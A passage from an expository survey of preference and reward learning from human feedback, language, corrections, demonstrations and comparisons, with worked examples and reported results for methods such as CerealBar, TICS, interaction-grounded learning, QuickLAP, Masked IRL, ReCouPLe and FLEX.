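MacGlashan and colleagues' system starts with no built-in knowledge of English. A designer gives it templates for two kinds of task, going to a room and taking an object to a room. Each task has a pass-or-fail reward like those from Williams and colleagues' parser, such as a reward for getting the yellow chair into the red room. The system writes each task as a string of formal symbols for the goal, the colours and the shapes. It then uses IBM Model 2, an early statistical translation model, to estimate how likely each symbol is to produce each English word.

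Training goes as follows:

1. The user gives a command, and the system works out the probability of each possible task.
2. It plans the best behaviour for every task and starts on the most probable one.
3. After each action it updates the probability of each task t with Bayes' rule, P(t | s, a, f) ∝ P(t) × P(f | s, a, t), taking the last factor from the feedback model. If another task becomes the most probable, it switches to that one.
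4. When the session ends, it pairs the command with every possible string of symbols, weights each pair by its final probability, and estimates the meanings of the words again.

Suppose the user says "go to the green room", and the robot considers the green room and the blue room equally likely. It takes a step towards the blue room. That step is right if the user meant blue and wrong if the user meant green. If a teacher of the first type in the table punishes the step, the probability that the user meant green becomes

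0.5 × 0.27 / (0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.03) = 0.9

and the robot turns round. If this teacher is silent, the probability stays at 0.5. Silence from the teacher who mostly punishes would lower it to 0.15, and the robot would carry on towards the blue room with more confidence. Steps that lead towards both rooms provide no evidence, whatever the response.

Suppose instead that the teacher who mostly punishes had punished the first step, which also gives green a probability of 0.9, and then stayed silent as the robot stepped towards the green room. The silence raises that probability to 0.98. At the end of the session, the command enters the training data with a weight of 0.98 on the green room and 0.02 on the blue one. This example alone doesn't determine whether "go" or "green" refers to the colour. A later command to go to the red room shares every word except the colour, which lets the translation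 model separate the meanings of the two words.

In the experiment, one of the researchers gave the agent seven training commands in a simulated home. Four were to go to rooms of different colours, and three were to move a blue chair, a purple bag and a yellow bag. The agent then carried out five test commands correctly in a new layout, including commands about a purple chair and a blue bag, neither of which it had encountered before.

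In a second run the trainer could only punish, and the researchers set μ⁺ to 0.7 and μ⁻ to 0.05. The agent misread just two of the seven training commands, so in the other five sessions it had only the trainer's silence to learn from. It got four of the five test commands right and corrected itself on the fifth after one punishment. Strictly, μ⁺ should be 1 for a trainer who never rewards, which would make silence slightly stronger evidence that the agent had acted correctly, at 6.2 to 1.

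This demonstration used a single expert, who chose the order of the commands to make them easy to learn. For example, when the agent first had to move something, there was only one object in the home. The method also plans for every task the command could mean, which becomes impractical in a larger world. The system uses the feedback only to work out which task the command names. It learns to translate words into a reward, but it still assumes that the command is complete and learns nothing about why the user wants the chair moved.

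### A follower that learns from its users

Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, deployed an agent that learned in this way from thousands of games with online workers. In the game, CerealBar, two players move around a 3D world and collect sets of matching cards. A human leader plans and types instructions for the follower, which the agent controls. The agent has a partial, first-person view and can move forward or backward, turn left or right, and stop to mark the instruction complete. While the follower carries out an instruction, the leader can press a positive or a negative button as often as they like. They can also reboot the follower, which ends the instruction and adds a negative signal.

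#### From button presses to rewards

People react with a delay, so the system subtracts 0.2 seconds from the time of each press and assigns the press to the action that was under way at that moment. With a positive press as +1 and a negative one as −1, the reward for action i is

rᵢ = the sign of Σ fⱼ, over all presses j with wᵢ < wⱼ − 0.2 ≤ wᵢ₊₁

where wᵢ is the time at which the leader sees action i begin and wⱼ is the time of the press. Two positive presses and one negative press make a reward of +1. If the presses cancel out, or there are none, the system doesn't use the action for training. Under this rule, 63.1% of actions received a reward.

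Leaders sometimes wait to see where a turn is heading before they judge it. When an action has no reward, the system therefore gives it the reward of the next action that has one, looking up to eight actions ahead. If the agent turns left, takes two steps and receives a positive press on the second step, all three actions get +1. A negative reward for stopping isn't passed back, presumably because the steps before a premature stop may have been fine. A few other rules specific to the card game remove feedback that is probably mistaken. Together these changes raised the share of actions with a reward to 82.2%. The share of wrong rewards stayed at about 7%, according to a manual check of 100 instructions.

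#### The update

After each round of games, the researchers train the follower from scratch on all the data so far. For an instruction x, an observation o and an action a with reward r, the change to the network's parameters follows

c × r × ∇ log π(a | x, o)

where ∇ log π(a | x, o) is the direction that makes the action more probable. A reward of +1 moves the parameters in that direction, and −1 moves them the other way. The factor c is

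c = min(1, π(a | x, o) / π_old(a | x, o))

where π_old is the policy that was playing when the user gave the feedback. Suppose the old policy took a wrong turn with probability 0.5, and training has already reduced this to 0.1. Then c is 0.2, and the punishment has only a fifth of its original force. Without this factor, the updates from punished actions would grow without limit as those actions became rare. The cap at 1 keeps the network from fitting praised actions too closely.

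This is a contextual bandit method, so it maximises each action's immediate reward and ignores later rewards. Suhr and Artzi chose it for its simplicity, but it also prevents the pacing that Ho and colleagues observed. A dog that ignores later rewards would enter the house for a reward of 1 rather than step back for −0.5.

#### Eleven rounds with users

The follower first trained on 8,790 instructions from games between people. It then played 3,368 games over 11 rounds and received 46,573 instructions, at a cost of about $16,000. Workers judged a sample of 800 instructions per round, and every rebooted instruction counted as a failure.

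| Measure | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions carried out correctly | 66.7% | 82.1% |
| Average game score | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Positive feedback, per action | 44.9% | 60.3% |
| Negative feedback, per action | 10.1% | 4.7% |
| Instructions rebooted | 15.2% | 8.7% |

Some of the 15.4-point gain in accuracy could have come from the users, who were learning too. Over the rounds, the share of instructions that mentioned exactly one card rose from 81.5% to 88.7%, while instructions involving several cards, which are harder to follow, became less common. To separate the two effects, the researchers deployed the first and last versions of the agent side by side and assigned them to users at random, without telling users which one they had. The first version now scored 70.4%, 3.7 points more than it had with inexperienced users, and the last version scored 83.6%. Training therefore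 accounts for a 13.2-point difference between agents playing with the same experienced users, and the users' adaptation accounts for roughly a fifth of the total improvement.

A second experiment compared variants of the method over five rounds. Passing rewards back to earlier actions helped a little at first (80.3% against 78.1% in the third round), but the simpler rule soon did as well. Discarding negative feedback did more harm. In the fourth round, a follower trained on praise alone scored 76.8%, against 81.0% for one trained on both praise and negative feedback. Another variant started with about a quarter of the human games, and its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 64.2% after five rounds. Users rated just 2% of its first-round games positively.

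Agents that learned from feedback also did about as well as agents given a similar number of extra games between people as demonstrations, and those games are more expensive to collect. The comparison covers only three rounds, after which the researchers had no more human games to add.

The follower processes each instruction without any history, so it would have no way to interpret an instruction to do the same again. Feedback from all users also trains a single policy, which makes the follower better at following instructions in general but doesn't adapt it to a particular leader's preferences. Suhr and Artzi suggest adding history and replacing the buttons with written comments, which would carry more information than a single press.

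### Gestures with no agreed meaning

CerealBar players had to use the buttons and language they were given, but a teacher standing in front of a robot might prefer their own gestures. *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) describes a system called TICS that learns what such gestures mean while it learns the task. TICS starts with nods defined as praise and head shakes as criticism. It also recognises a fixed set of hand gestures as instructions, but has to learn which action each one stands for.

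The system has four parts:

- The Task Model keeps a number p(s, a) for how strongly it prefers action a in state s. A nod raises the number for the action just taken, and a shake lowers it.
- The Contingency Model counts which gestures the teacher has made in each state and remembers the most frequent one, so that the teacher doesn't have to repeat it.
- The Instruction Model keeps a similar number p(i, a) for each gesture i. Whenever the Task Model changes p(s, a), the Instruction Model makes the same change to p(i, a) for the gesture associated with that state.
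- The Shaping Component chooses between the recommendations of the Task Model and the Instruction Model. It follows the more confident one, measuring confidence by the gap in probability between the best action and the second best.

If the teacher raises a fist in ten states, praise for an action in one of them is also evidence about that action in the other nine. With gestures, the robot has to learn one gesture per state and one value for each pair of gesture and action, instead of a value for every pair of state and action. For a task with 864 states, nine actions and nine gestures, this reduces the number of quantities to learn from 7,776 to 945.

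In simulations with a perfect teacher, adding gestures to nods and shakes cut the number of steps needed to learn an object-sorting task from 503 to 103, and a maze from 393 to 39. These figures are the 99th percentile of 1,000 sessions, so they are close to the worst case. When 30% of the gestures were wrong, the maze took 253 steps, still fewer than without gestures, but sorting took 568, slightly more than without them. When half were wrong, both tasks took far longer than with nods and shakes alone.

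The robot can also learn from a fixed reward function for reaching the goal, without nods or head shakes from the teacher. In the maze, this took about 25,000 steps without gestures and 3,000 when the teacher gestured in every state, but about 67,000 when the teacher gestured in only half of the states. Many squares in the maze have two equally good moves. If the robot has already learned one of them and the teacher's gesture means the other, the robot attaches the wrong meaning to the gesture and applies it elsewhere. The problem disappeared in a simpler maze with one best move per square, and also when the teacher could nod and shake their head to correct the misunderstanding.

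Najar and colleagues also tested the system on a physical robot that sorted objects on a table. With gestures, the average training session in the harder version lasted 31 minutes instead of 67, and the robot needed about half as many signals from the teacher. The teacher was the first author, who used exactly one gesture per action and could check on the robot's screen which gesture it had stored. People who don't know how the system works would probably be less consistent.

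TICS depends on the robot knowing that a nod means "good". In earlier work that Najar and colleagues discuss, Grizou and colleagues give a robot a list of possible tasks and a list of possible meanings for the teacher's signals. The robot looks for the pair that best fits the history. Suppose a teacher wants the robot to go to one of three rooms and uses the words "bim" and "bop" for right and wrong, but the robot doesn't know which word means which. It hears "bim" when it steps towards the red room and "bop" when it steps towards the green or blue room. If the goal is the red room, "bim" always means right and "bop" always means wrong. If the goal is the green room, "bop" must mean both right and wrong, so the robot can reject that goal. It can reject the blue room for the same reason.

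The method cannot identify the goal when the only rooms are red and blue. If the teacher says "bim" for red and "bop" for blue, red could be the goal and "bim" praise, or blue could be the goal and "bim" criticism. More teaching of this kind will not show which interpretation is correct.

### Learning which response means "yes"

Interaction-grounded learning addresses this problem in general, for cases in which nobody has told the learner what any of the feedback means. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) suggest two possible applications, a smart speaker that learns how its owner expresses pleasure or annoyance and a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's signals. In each round the learner sees a context x, takes an action a and observes feedback y, such as a sound or a brain signal. Each round also has a reward r of 0 or 1, which the learner never sees.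 The learner has to find both a good policy π and a decoder ψ that estimates the reward from the feedback.

Choosing the policy and decoder with the highest decoded reward doesn't work. A decoder that reads everything as praise gives every policy a perfect score. The learner instead maximises its advantage over a policy π_bad that acts at random:

V(π, ψ) − V(π_bad, ψ) = (V(π) − V(π_bad)) × Δψ

On the left, V(π, ψ) is a policy's average decoded reward. On the right, V(π) is its true average reward, and Δψ is how much higher the decoder's average output is when the true reward is 1 than when it is 0. A decoder that decodes everything as praise has a Δψ of 0 and no longer helps.

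Xie and colleagues prove that this works under three assumptions:

- The feedback contains information about the reward.
- Once the reward is known, the feedback doesn't depend on the context or the action. The speaker's owner has to sound equally annoyed by a wrong song and a wrong weather report.
- Random actions are usually wrong.

The third assumption determines the sign of the feedback. The right-hand side of the equation is a product, so it is also positive when both factors are negative, which happens when a policy worse than random is paired with a decoder that swaps praise and criticism. With ten options, one of them right, a random policy succeeds 10% of the time. A perfect policy with a correct decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. A policy that is always wrong, with a reversed decoder, scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the learner chooses the correct pair. With two options, both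 pairs score 0.5, as in the two-room example. The learner must also collect enough random trials before it acts on what it has learned, because with little data it can choose the reversed pair by chance.

In the test, the learner guessed which digit a handwritten image showed. It then received a picture of a handwritten 1 if it was right and a 0 if it was wrong, but was not given the meaning of these pictures. After 60,000 examples it recognised 82.2% of digits. The same kind of learner reached 85.6% when given explicit right-or-wrong feedback, and 90.6% when given the correct digit. The first two results varied by more than four points between runs, so giving the learner the meaning of the feedback made little difference here.

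The learner could have solved this test by sorting the feedback pictures into two groups, but Xie and colleagues show that sorting isn't enough in general. They imagine ten versions of the task. In each version, a different digit means "right" and the other nine mean "wrong". If the learner guesses at random, all ten digits appear equally often in every version, so it can't tell from the pictures alone which version it is in. It also has to consider which guesses came before each picture.

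### Feedback that contains the action

The second assumption often fails, because people react to what they see. If someone watches a screen to check whether a computer has guessed the number they are thinking of, their brain activity will reflect both the number on the screen and their satisfaction with it. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly the original method can fail in such cases, using an example in which the learner must name a number from 1 to 10. The feedback is the number it named if it was wrong, and the next number up if it was right, with 1 following 10.

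A policy that always answers correctly produces all ten feedback numbers equally often, as does random guessing, so it has no advantage over random guessing under any decoder the learner tries. A policy that always answers "1" is correct only 10% of the time, but it receives the feedback "1" 90% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. A decoder that treats this feedback as praise therefore gives the policy an apparent advantage of 0.8.

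The repair is to learn a separate decoder for each action, so that the learner compares the feedback to "1" only with other feedback to "1". For each action a, it trains a predictor f, which guesses from the context whether the action is right, and a decoder ψ, which guesses the same thing from the feedback. The two should agree on real pairs of context and feedback, and disagree on pairs that the learner has made by shuffling the data. The quantity to minimise is

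E_real[(f(x) − ψ(y))²] − E_shuffled[(f(x) − ψ(y))²]

which equals −2 times the covariance of f(x) and ψ(y). Minimising it finds the predictor and decoder that rise and fall together most strongly. The shuffled pairs are necessary because f and ψ could otherwise agree perfectly by both always answering 0.

This separates the feedback to each action into two groups but doesn't show which group is praise, since reversing both f and ψ leaves the covariance unchanged. The learner would observe the same data if a brain signal that means "right" meant "wrong" instead and every correct answer were incorrect. To distinguish these cases, it needs a baseline policy whose success rate with each action is known to be clearly below or above one half. Random guessing is enough in the number task. When the learner answers "1" at random, it is right 10% of the time, so if the decoder for that action classifies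 90% of those answers as right, the learner reverses the decoder.

The feedback still can't depend on the context, given the action and the reward. A traveller would break this rule by sighing whenever fares are high, even if the assistant has found the best flight available. An assistant that learned this way could mistake the sigh for criticism of its choice.

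## Combining language with corrections, demonstrations and comparisons

A traveller's sigh is ambiguous until the traveller adds "fares are awful this week". Corrections, demonstrations and comparisons are often just as ambiguous, and a few words can show which feature the person cares about. To use such signals together, an assistant has to turn each into evidence about the same preference weights θ.

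### Every signal as a choice

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat every signal as a choice the person makes, often without thinking of it as one. Each kind of signal needs a choice set C, which contains everything the person could have done, and a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to behaviour. The grounding is necessary because a reward function can score a route or a flight but not a word or a push. The noisy-choice rule then gives the probability of option c:

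P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. For three common signals, this works out as follows:

| Signal | Choice set | Grounding | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison: x₁ over x₂ | x₁ and x₂ | Each option stands for itself | exp(β r(x₁)) / [exp(β r(x₁)) + exp(β r(x₂))] |
| Correction: a push on a robot arm | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to follow the push | exp(β r(bent path)) / the sum of the same term over all possible pushes |
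| Reward of +1 | +1 and −1 | +1 stands for what the robot did, −1 for what the person expected | exp(β r(done)) / [exp(β r(done)) + exp(β r(expected))] |

In the last row, praise depends on how the result compares with what the user expected. The big spender from the flight example values flights A, B and C at 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. With β = 5, if the assistant books C, the big spender has an 82% chance of praising it if they expected B, but an 18% chance if they expected A.

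The choice set matters just as much, and the assistant usually has to guess which options the user was considering when they made a correction. Suppose the assistant books C and the user switches to B. If B was the only other flight with free seats, the switch favours the JetBlue loyalist over the big spender by 3.7 to 1, because B is cheaper. If A was also available, both users would probably have chosen it, but the loyalist would have done so more reliably, so the same switch favours the big spender by 1.4 to 1.

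The formula also covers demonstrations, switching a robot off, and the reward functions people write in inverse reward design. It interprets an instruction as all the behaviours that fit it, each equally likely. A robot that never moves satisfies "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted that would have said something else, so considering the choice set (the other things the person could have said) corrects the literal reading. This corresponds to α = 1 in Lin and colleagues' model.

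### Multiplying the evidence

If the signals are independent once the reward is fixed, the probability of receiving all of them is a product:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r, C₁) × … × P(cₙ | r, Cₙ)

Each factor can have its own choice set, grounding and β. The planner CLIPS multiplies likelihoods in the same way to infer a person's current goal from their actions and an incomplete command.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the benefit of combining types of feedback with a robot arm that must balance efficiency against its distances from a person and a table. A written reward that worked in two training environments left many possible sets of weights for these goals, and some of them led to bad paths in two new environments. After one improved path and one comparison were added, all the remaining sets of weights produced the right path in all four environments. The signals in this example contain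 no errors, so real users would need to give more feedback.

Two signals are not independent when they express the same reaction. Suppose a user says "good choice", which favours one type of user by 3 to 1, and a second later gives a five-star rating, which favours the same type by 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios gives 9 to 1, but if the rating only repeats the praise, the evidence is still 3 to 1.

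It also fails when people can choose which kind of signal to give. In a simulated grid with lava, a person could either correct the robot's path or switch it off. On one map, every correction led through lava, so switching off was best. A robot that took the rejected corrections into account became more certain that lava was bad. On another map, the person corrected the robot even though they could have switched it off, which showed that reaching the goal mattered. Robots that accounted for the choice of signal behaved better on new maps. But when the simulated person picked the signal type at random, a robot that assumed the choice was deliberate did noticeably worse than one that ignored the choice.

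### Which kinds of feedback to combine

In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed down the reward fastest at first, while comparisons became more useful later. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal for error-free feedback. With five queries of one kind, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards, because a demonstration is treated as better than every alternative, while a comparison ranks one option above only one other. With unlimited queries, comparisons left the smallest set, since they can also rank two poor attempts that nobody would demonstrate. Even unlimited feedback in one environment left some ambiguity about the reward.

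Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and driving. They generated 10,000 ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions, trained a reward model on each kind, and trained agents on the learned rewards. The two descriptive kinds generally led to the best agents, although demonstrations did better in a swimming task. Descriptions were also more robust to errors that the researchers added to the feedback.

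Averaging all six reward models worked as well as using the best single kind of feedback for one walking robot, HalfCheetah. For another, Walker2d, it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. Giving more weight to the models that were more certain did not solve the problem. This is a weaker test of combining feedback than it looks, because averaging finished reward models includes a bad model's errors, whereas multiplying likelihoods with a suitable β can discount unreliable signals before the system settles on a reward.

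The success of descriptions also depends on how they were simulated. A program sorted thousands of situations and actions into clusters and labelled each cluster with its average true reward. No user could describe their preferences that thoroughly, but people can say a few words while they correct something.

### A nudge and "Stay away!"

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for learning from a correction and a remark made at the same time. Suppose a semi-autonomous car is heading towards a traffic cone with a puddle beside it. The driver nudges the steering wheel and says "Stay away!" The nudge takes the car further from both objects, and the driver doesn't name either one.

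The car scores a path ξ by θ·Φ(ξ), where Φ adds up the features along the path. In this example there are two, safe distance from cones and safe distance from puddles, and both weights start at 0. The update has five steps:

1. The system subtracts the features of the planned path from those of the corrected path. Suppose the difference ΔΦ is 0.4 for the cone and 0.3 for the puddle.
2. A language model reads the remark along with these differences and marks each feature as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). This is the attention mask. After "Stay away!" both features get a 1.
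3. A second call to the language model proposes a shift μ in each weight and a confidence m between 0 and 1. Suppose it proposes 1.0 for the cone and 0.4 for the puddle, with a confidence of 0.5 in each.
4. The system turns the mask and the confidence into variances. The prior variance v, which limits how far a weight can move, is 1 for a relevant feature and almost 0 for an irrelevant one. The variance of the proposed shift is σ² = ((1 − m)/m)², so a confidence of 0.5 gives σ² = 1. (Both formulas have scale settings, which are 1 here, and tiny constants.)
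5. The system combines everything into one new estimate of each weight.

The last step needs a likelihood for the correction:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ≈ exp(θ·ΔΦ − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

Here ξ_R is the planned path and ξ_H is the corrected one. Corrections are more likely when they improve the path by the driver's own standards, and the λ term reflects people's reluctance to make large corrections. The expression omits the denominator of the noisy-choice rule, which would compare this correction with all the others the driver could have made.

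Let d be the change in one weight. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

ΔΦ·d − d²/(2v) − (μ − d)²/(2σ²)

The terms come from the correction, the prior and the remark, in that order. Setting the slope to zero gives the update:

d = (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (σ²/v + 1)

For the cone this is (0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 0.70, and for the puddle it is (0.3 + 0.4)/2 = 0.35. If the driver had said "Stay away from the cones!", the language model might have marked only the cone as relevant and proposed a shift of 1.8 with a confidence of 0.8.

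| Feedback | Change in cone weight | Change in puddle weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge alone | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Nudge and "Stay away!" | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Nudge and "Stay away from the cones!" | 1.72 | 0.00 |

The car learns from the nudge alone to avoid puddles almost as much as cones. The vague remark helps somewhat, because the language model can infer that cones are probably the greater danger. The specific remark removes the confusion between the two.

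### How much the words helped

Abi Nader and colleagues report that QuickLAP reduced the error in the learned weights by over 70% compared with learning from corrections alone and with simpler ways of adding language. Their results for each driving scene, after four corrections and averaged over six phrasings, are more mixed. One baseline uses only the correction, and the other also uses the mask but not the proposed shift.

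| Scene | Correction only | Correction and mask | QuickLAP | Reduction against correction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, one cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Two lanes, cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Three lanes, cone, puddle and car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 23% |
| Four lanes, several of each | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 35% |

The reduction reached 70% only in the two simplest scenes, and it was 56% in a separate test with a robot arm. Compared with the baseline with the mask, the reduction ranged from 17% to 75%. Across the scenes, the error was 0.51 with the correction alone, 0.28 when the simulated driver also said "Be careful", and 0.17 with the clearer "Steer clear of the cone".

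In these simulations, a version that used only the proposed shift in its update did as well as the full method. The language model was still given what the correction had changed, so this version did not learn from words alone. The result was similar with 12 expert users of the robot arm. But when 15 non-experts taught the simulated car with a real steering wheel, the full method had significantly lower error than both the language-only and correction-only versions. These users said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any of the car's features.

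The non-experts also preferred the full method overall to learning from corrections alone and found it easier to understand, but they did not find it significantly easier to use or more predictable. Everyone copied a driving style that the researchers had shown them, so, as in the flight-booking game, the preferences were not their own.

### What the confidence score does

QuickLAP relies on the language model to report its own confidence accurately, and small differences in that number matter. With the settings used above, the proposed shift and the correction get these shares of the update for a relevant feature:

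| Reported confidence | Weight on the proposed shift | Weight on the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% |

A model that outputs a confidence of 0.9 when 0.5 would be accurate therefore leaves the driver's steering with almost no influence. At a confidence of exactly 1, σ² is 0, and the formula as written adds the whole proposed shift even to features that the mask marks as irrelevant. The prompt includes an instruction to be conservative, which partly guards against this. Abi Nader and colleagues assumed that the confidence scores were reasonably calibrated and did not test this, for example by altering the scores and measuring how much the results worsened.

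The remark and the correction also aren't independent sources, because the correction affects how the system interprets the remark. The language model receives ΔΦ before it proposes a shift, and its prompt describes the current weights as already updated for the correction. The system also limits the proposed shift for each feature to five times the size of that feature's ΔΦ. If a startled driver steers twice as far as intended and doubles ΔΦ, the correction's contribution and the limit on the language's contribution both double. If the driver says "slow down" but only turns the wheel, and the speed feature doesn't change, the limit is zero and the car learns nothing about speed.

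Keeping the sources separate would do more harm than good, at least with vague remarks. With the correction hidden, the language model could no longer work out what "Stay away!" referred to, and the error rose substantially. A more careful model could let the language model use the correction to identify the object but not to judge how strongly the driver feels about it.

### Words that rule out features

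A demonstration has the same weakness as a nudge, but to a greater degree, because a whole path differs from the alternatives in many ways. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that hands over a coffee mug near a person, a table and a laptop. The arm's reward function is a neural network that takes as input an instruction and 19 numbers describing the scene. With few demonstrations, a network like this can learn to rely on coincidences, such as where the person was sitting whenever the arm avoided the laptop.

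The method has a language model mark which of the 19 numbers matter for the instruction. For "Stay away from the laptop", these are the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop. During training, the system adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalises the network if its reward changes:

L = L_IRL + λ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with number j altered) − r(s)|

L_IRL measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations, and mⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant. With a penalty, the network can still use a number marked irrelevant if the demonstrations clearly require it. Deleting those numbers would be simpler, but one wrong mark would then remove information permanently.

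Demonstrations can also clarify the instruction. If the user says only "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest path between the same points. A detour around the table suggests "Stay away from the table". The system then uses the completed instruction to mark which numbers are relevant.

In simulation, the learned reward picked the better of two new paths up to 15% more often than a network that read the instruction but had no mask, and it needed up to 4.7 times less data. On a real arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, the gap between the paths it selected and the best available ones was 45% smaller. With perfect masks instead of the language model's, the gap was 59% smaller, so errors in the language model's masks still led to worse choices.

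The clarification step was right 76.4% of the time in a fairly easy test, where each preference concerned only one of three objects. With it, the language model marked fewer irrelevant items as relevant, so precision (the share of marked items that mattered) rose from 53% to 71%. But recall (the share of relevant items that it marked) fell slightly, from 91% to 88%. A wrong guess about the missing word can remove the object the user meant. Hwang and colleagues also trained their networks on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, and an assistant couldn't tell which round that was without already knowing what the user meant.

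### A reason for each comparison

Comparisons carry even less information than demonstrations, at most one bit each. Suppose a user always prefers the robot to pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one. A reward based on colour fits every answer but fails when the large box is blue. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ask for a short reason with each comparison, such as "the cube is larger".

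Their method, ReCouPLe, represents both the robot's behaviour and the reason as lists of numbers. It splits the list for the behaviour into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder at right angles to it. If the reason points along the first of two axes, for example, (3, 2) splits into (3, 0) and (0, 2). The reward splits in the same way:

r = r_reason + r_rest

Training requires r_reason to explain the user's choice. The stricter of two versions also pushes r_rest to be equal for the two options, so that colour can't account for the preference. r_rest can still carry task information that the reason left out.

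The researchers trained reward models on simulated cube tasks in which colour and size always went together, then swapped the colours. After training on two tasks, adding reasons to the comparisons raised accuracy from 60% to 82% on the picking task and from 82% to 94% on the placing task. With four training tasks, the gains were smaller, and accuracy on the pulling task fell from 91% to 86%. The extra tasks already helped separate size from colour, because the larger cube was red in some and blue in others. When only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason, accuracy on the picking task was still 78%.

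In this experiment, a program supplied the same true reason every time, and the task description already contained the words "the larger cube". A second set of tasks used more varied reasons, drawn from the components of the true reward, and accuracy on a task not seen in training rose from 55% to 66%. Real users may give a reason that sounds sensible but didn't drive their choice, and the method would then train the reward to ignore the real reason.

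### Changing the list of features

QuickLAP can only adjust weights for features that someone has already listed. If the driver swerves around a pothole and the list contains only cones and puddles, learning from the swerve alone makes the car avoid both more strongly. A remark about the pothole could lead the language model to mark both features as irrelevant, which prevents the mistake, but the car still can't learn to avoid potholes.

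FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), uses language to edit the list itself and leaves the weights to demonstrations. When a user tells a robot carrying coffee "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can make three kinds of edit:

- ADD writes code for a missing feature, here the distance from the laptop.
- GENERALIZE widens a feature to similar objects, so that distance from the laptop becomes distance from any electronic device.
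- MASK removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as the distance from a wooden bowl.

The researchers scored the resulting behaviour from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. In a grid world where the robot's list needed all three edits, FLEX scored 0.99. A method that only adds features scored 0.69, one that starts with a long list and only removes features scored 0.83, and a single request to rewrite the whole list scored 0.78. In longer tests with five successive corrections, FLEX usually learned the intended reward after one or two and kept it, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features built up.

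Twelve people then typed their own corrections for a simulated arm, and rated FLEX higher for understanding their intent than the add-only and remove-only methods. As in the QuickLAP studies, the researchers had assigned the preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. Most people share these preferences, and a language model can easily guess them. The paper reports that FLEX fails on personal or counterintuitive preferences. A user who worries about a borrowed laptop may not mind the robot passing over their own old phone, but GENERALIZE would protect both without asking which features the user meant.

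FLEX also assumes that a correction reveals only which features matter, not how much they matter. "Stay even further away from the laptop" breaks this assumption, because the laptop is already counted as a relevant feature and the correction shows that its weight is too low. FLEX does not use this information and has to learn the weight from another demonstration, whereas QuickLAP could raise it directly.

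## Adding up evidence over many interactions

A booking assistant usually serves the same user more than once. In the four-candidate example, the posterior from "the JetBlue flight" becomes the prior for the user's next trip.

### A second request from the same user

This time the screen shows two flights, D at (0, 1) and E at (0, 0). Neither is a JetBlue flight, and D is much cheaper. The user says "the cheap one".

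Suppose that people who want D use these words half the time. A user who cares only about JetBlue is indifferent between the two flights and picks D half the time, so p_action is 0.25 for that candidate. With α = 0.5, the update is:

| What the user likes | Prior | p_action | p_reward | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.33 |
| JetBlue, and cheap flights a little | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.400 | 0.63 |
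| Expensive flights | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheap flights | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.650 | 0.05 |

The posteriors add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding. The average weight on cheapness rises from 0.02 to 0.36, so the assistant would now book the cheaper of two flights when neither is JetBlue.

The probability that the user likes JetBlue also rises, from 0.80 to 0.95, although the second request wasn't about airlines and the screen showed no JetBlue flights. A taste for expensive flights was the main rival explanation for the first request, and the second request eliminates it. The order of the requests doesn't affect the result, because multiplication gives the same product either way.

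The zero in the table is a risk because no later evidence can raise a candidate's probability from 0, since anything times 0 is 0. A user who loves expensive flights might ask for "the cheap one" once, when buying a ticket for a friend, and the assistant could then never learn the user's real tastes. If the speaker model allowed a 1% chance of such a request, the candidate would keep a probability of 0.8%, which later evidence could raise.

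### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihoods gives wrong results when sentences aren't independent, just as it does with praise and a five-star rating for the same booking. Suppose the booking page fails to load after the first request, and the user repeats "the JetBlue flight" for the same three flights. The user has said nothing new, but an assistant that treats the repetition as new evidence will square the old likelihoods. The table shows the result of multiplying them in once, twice or ten times.

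| What the user likes | Once | Twice | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| JetBlue, and cheap flights a little | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Expensive flights | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.0002 |
| Cheap flights | 0.02 | 0.001 | Almost 0 |

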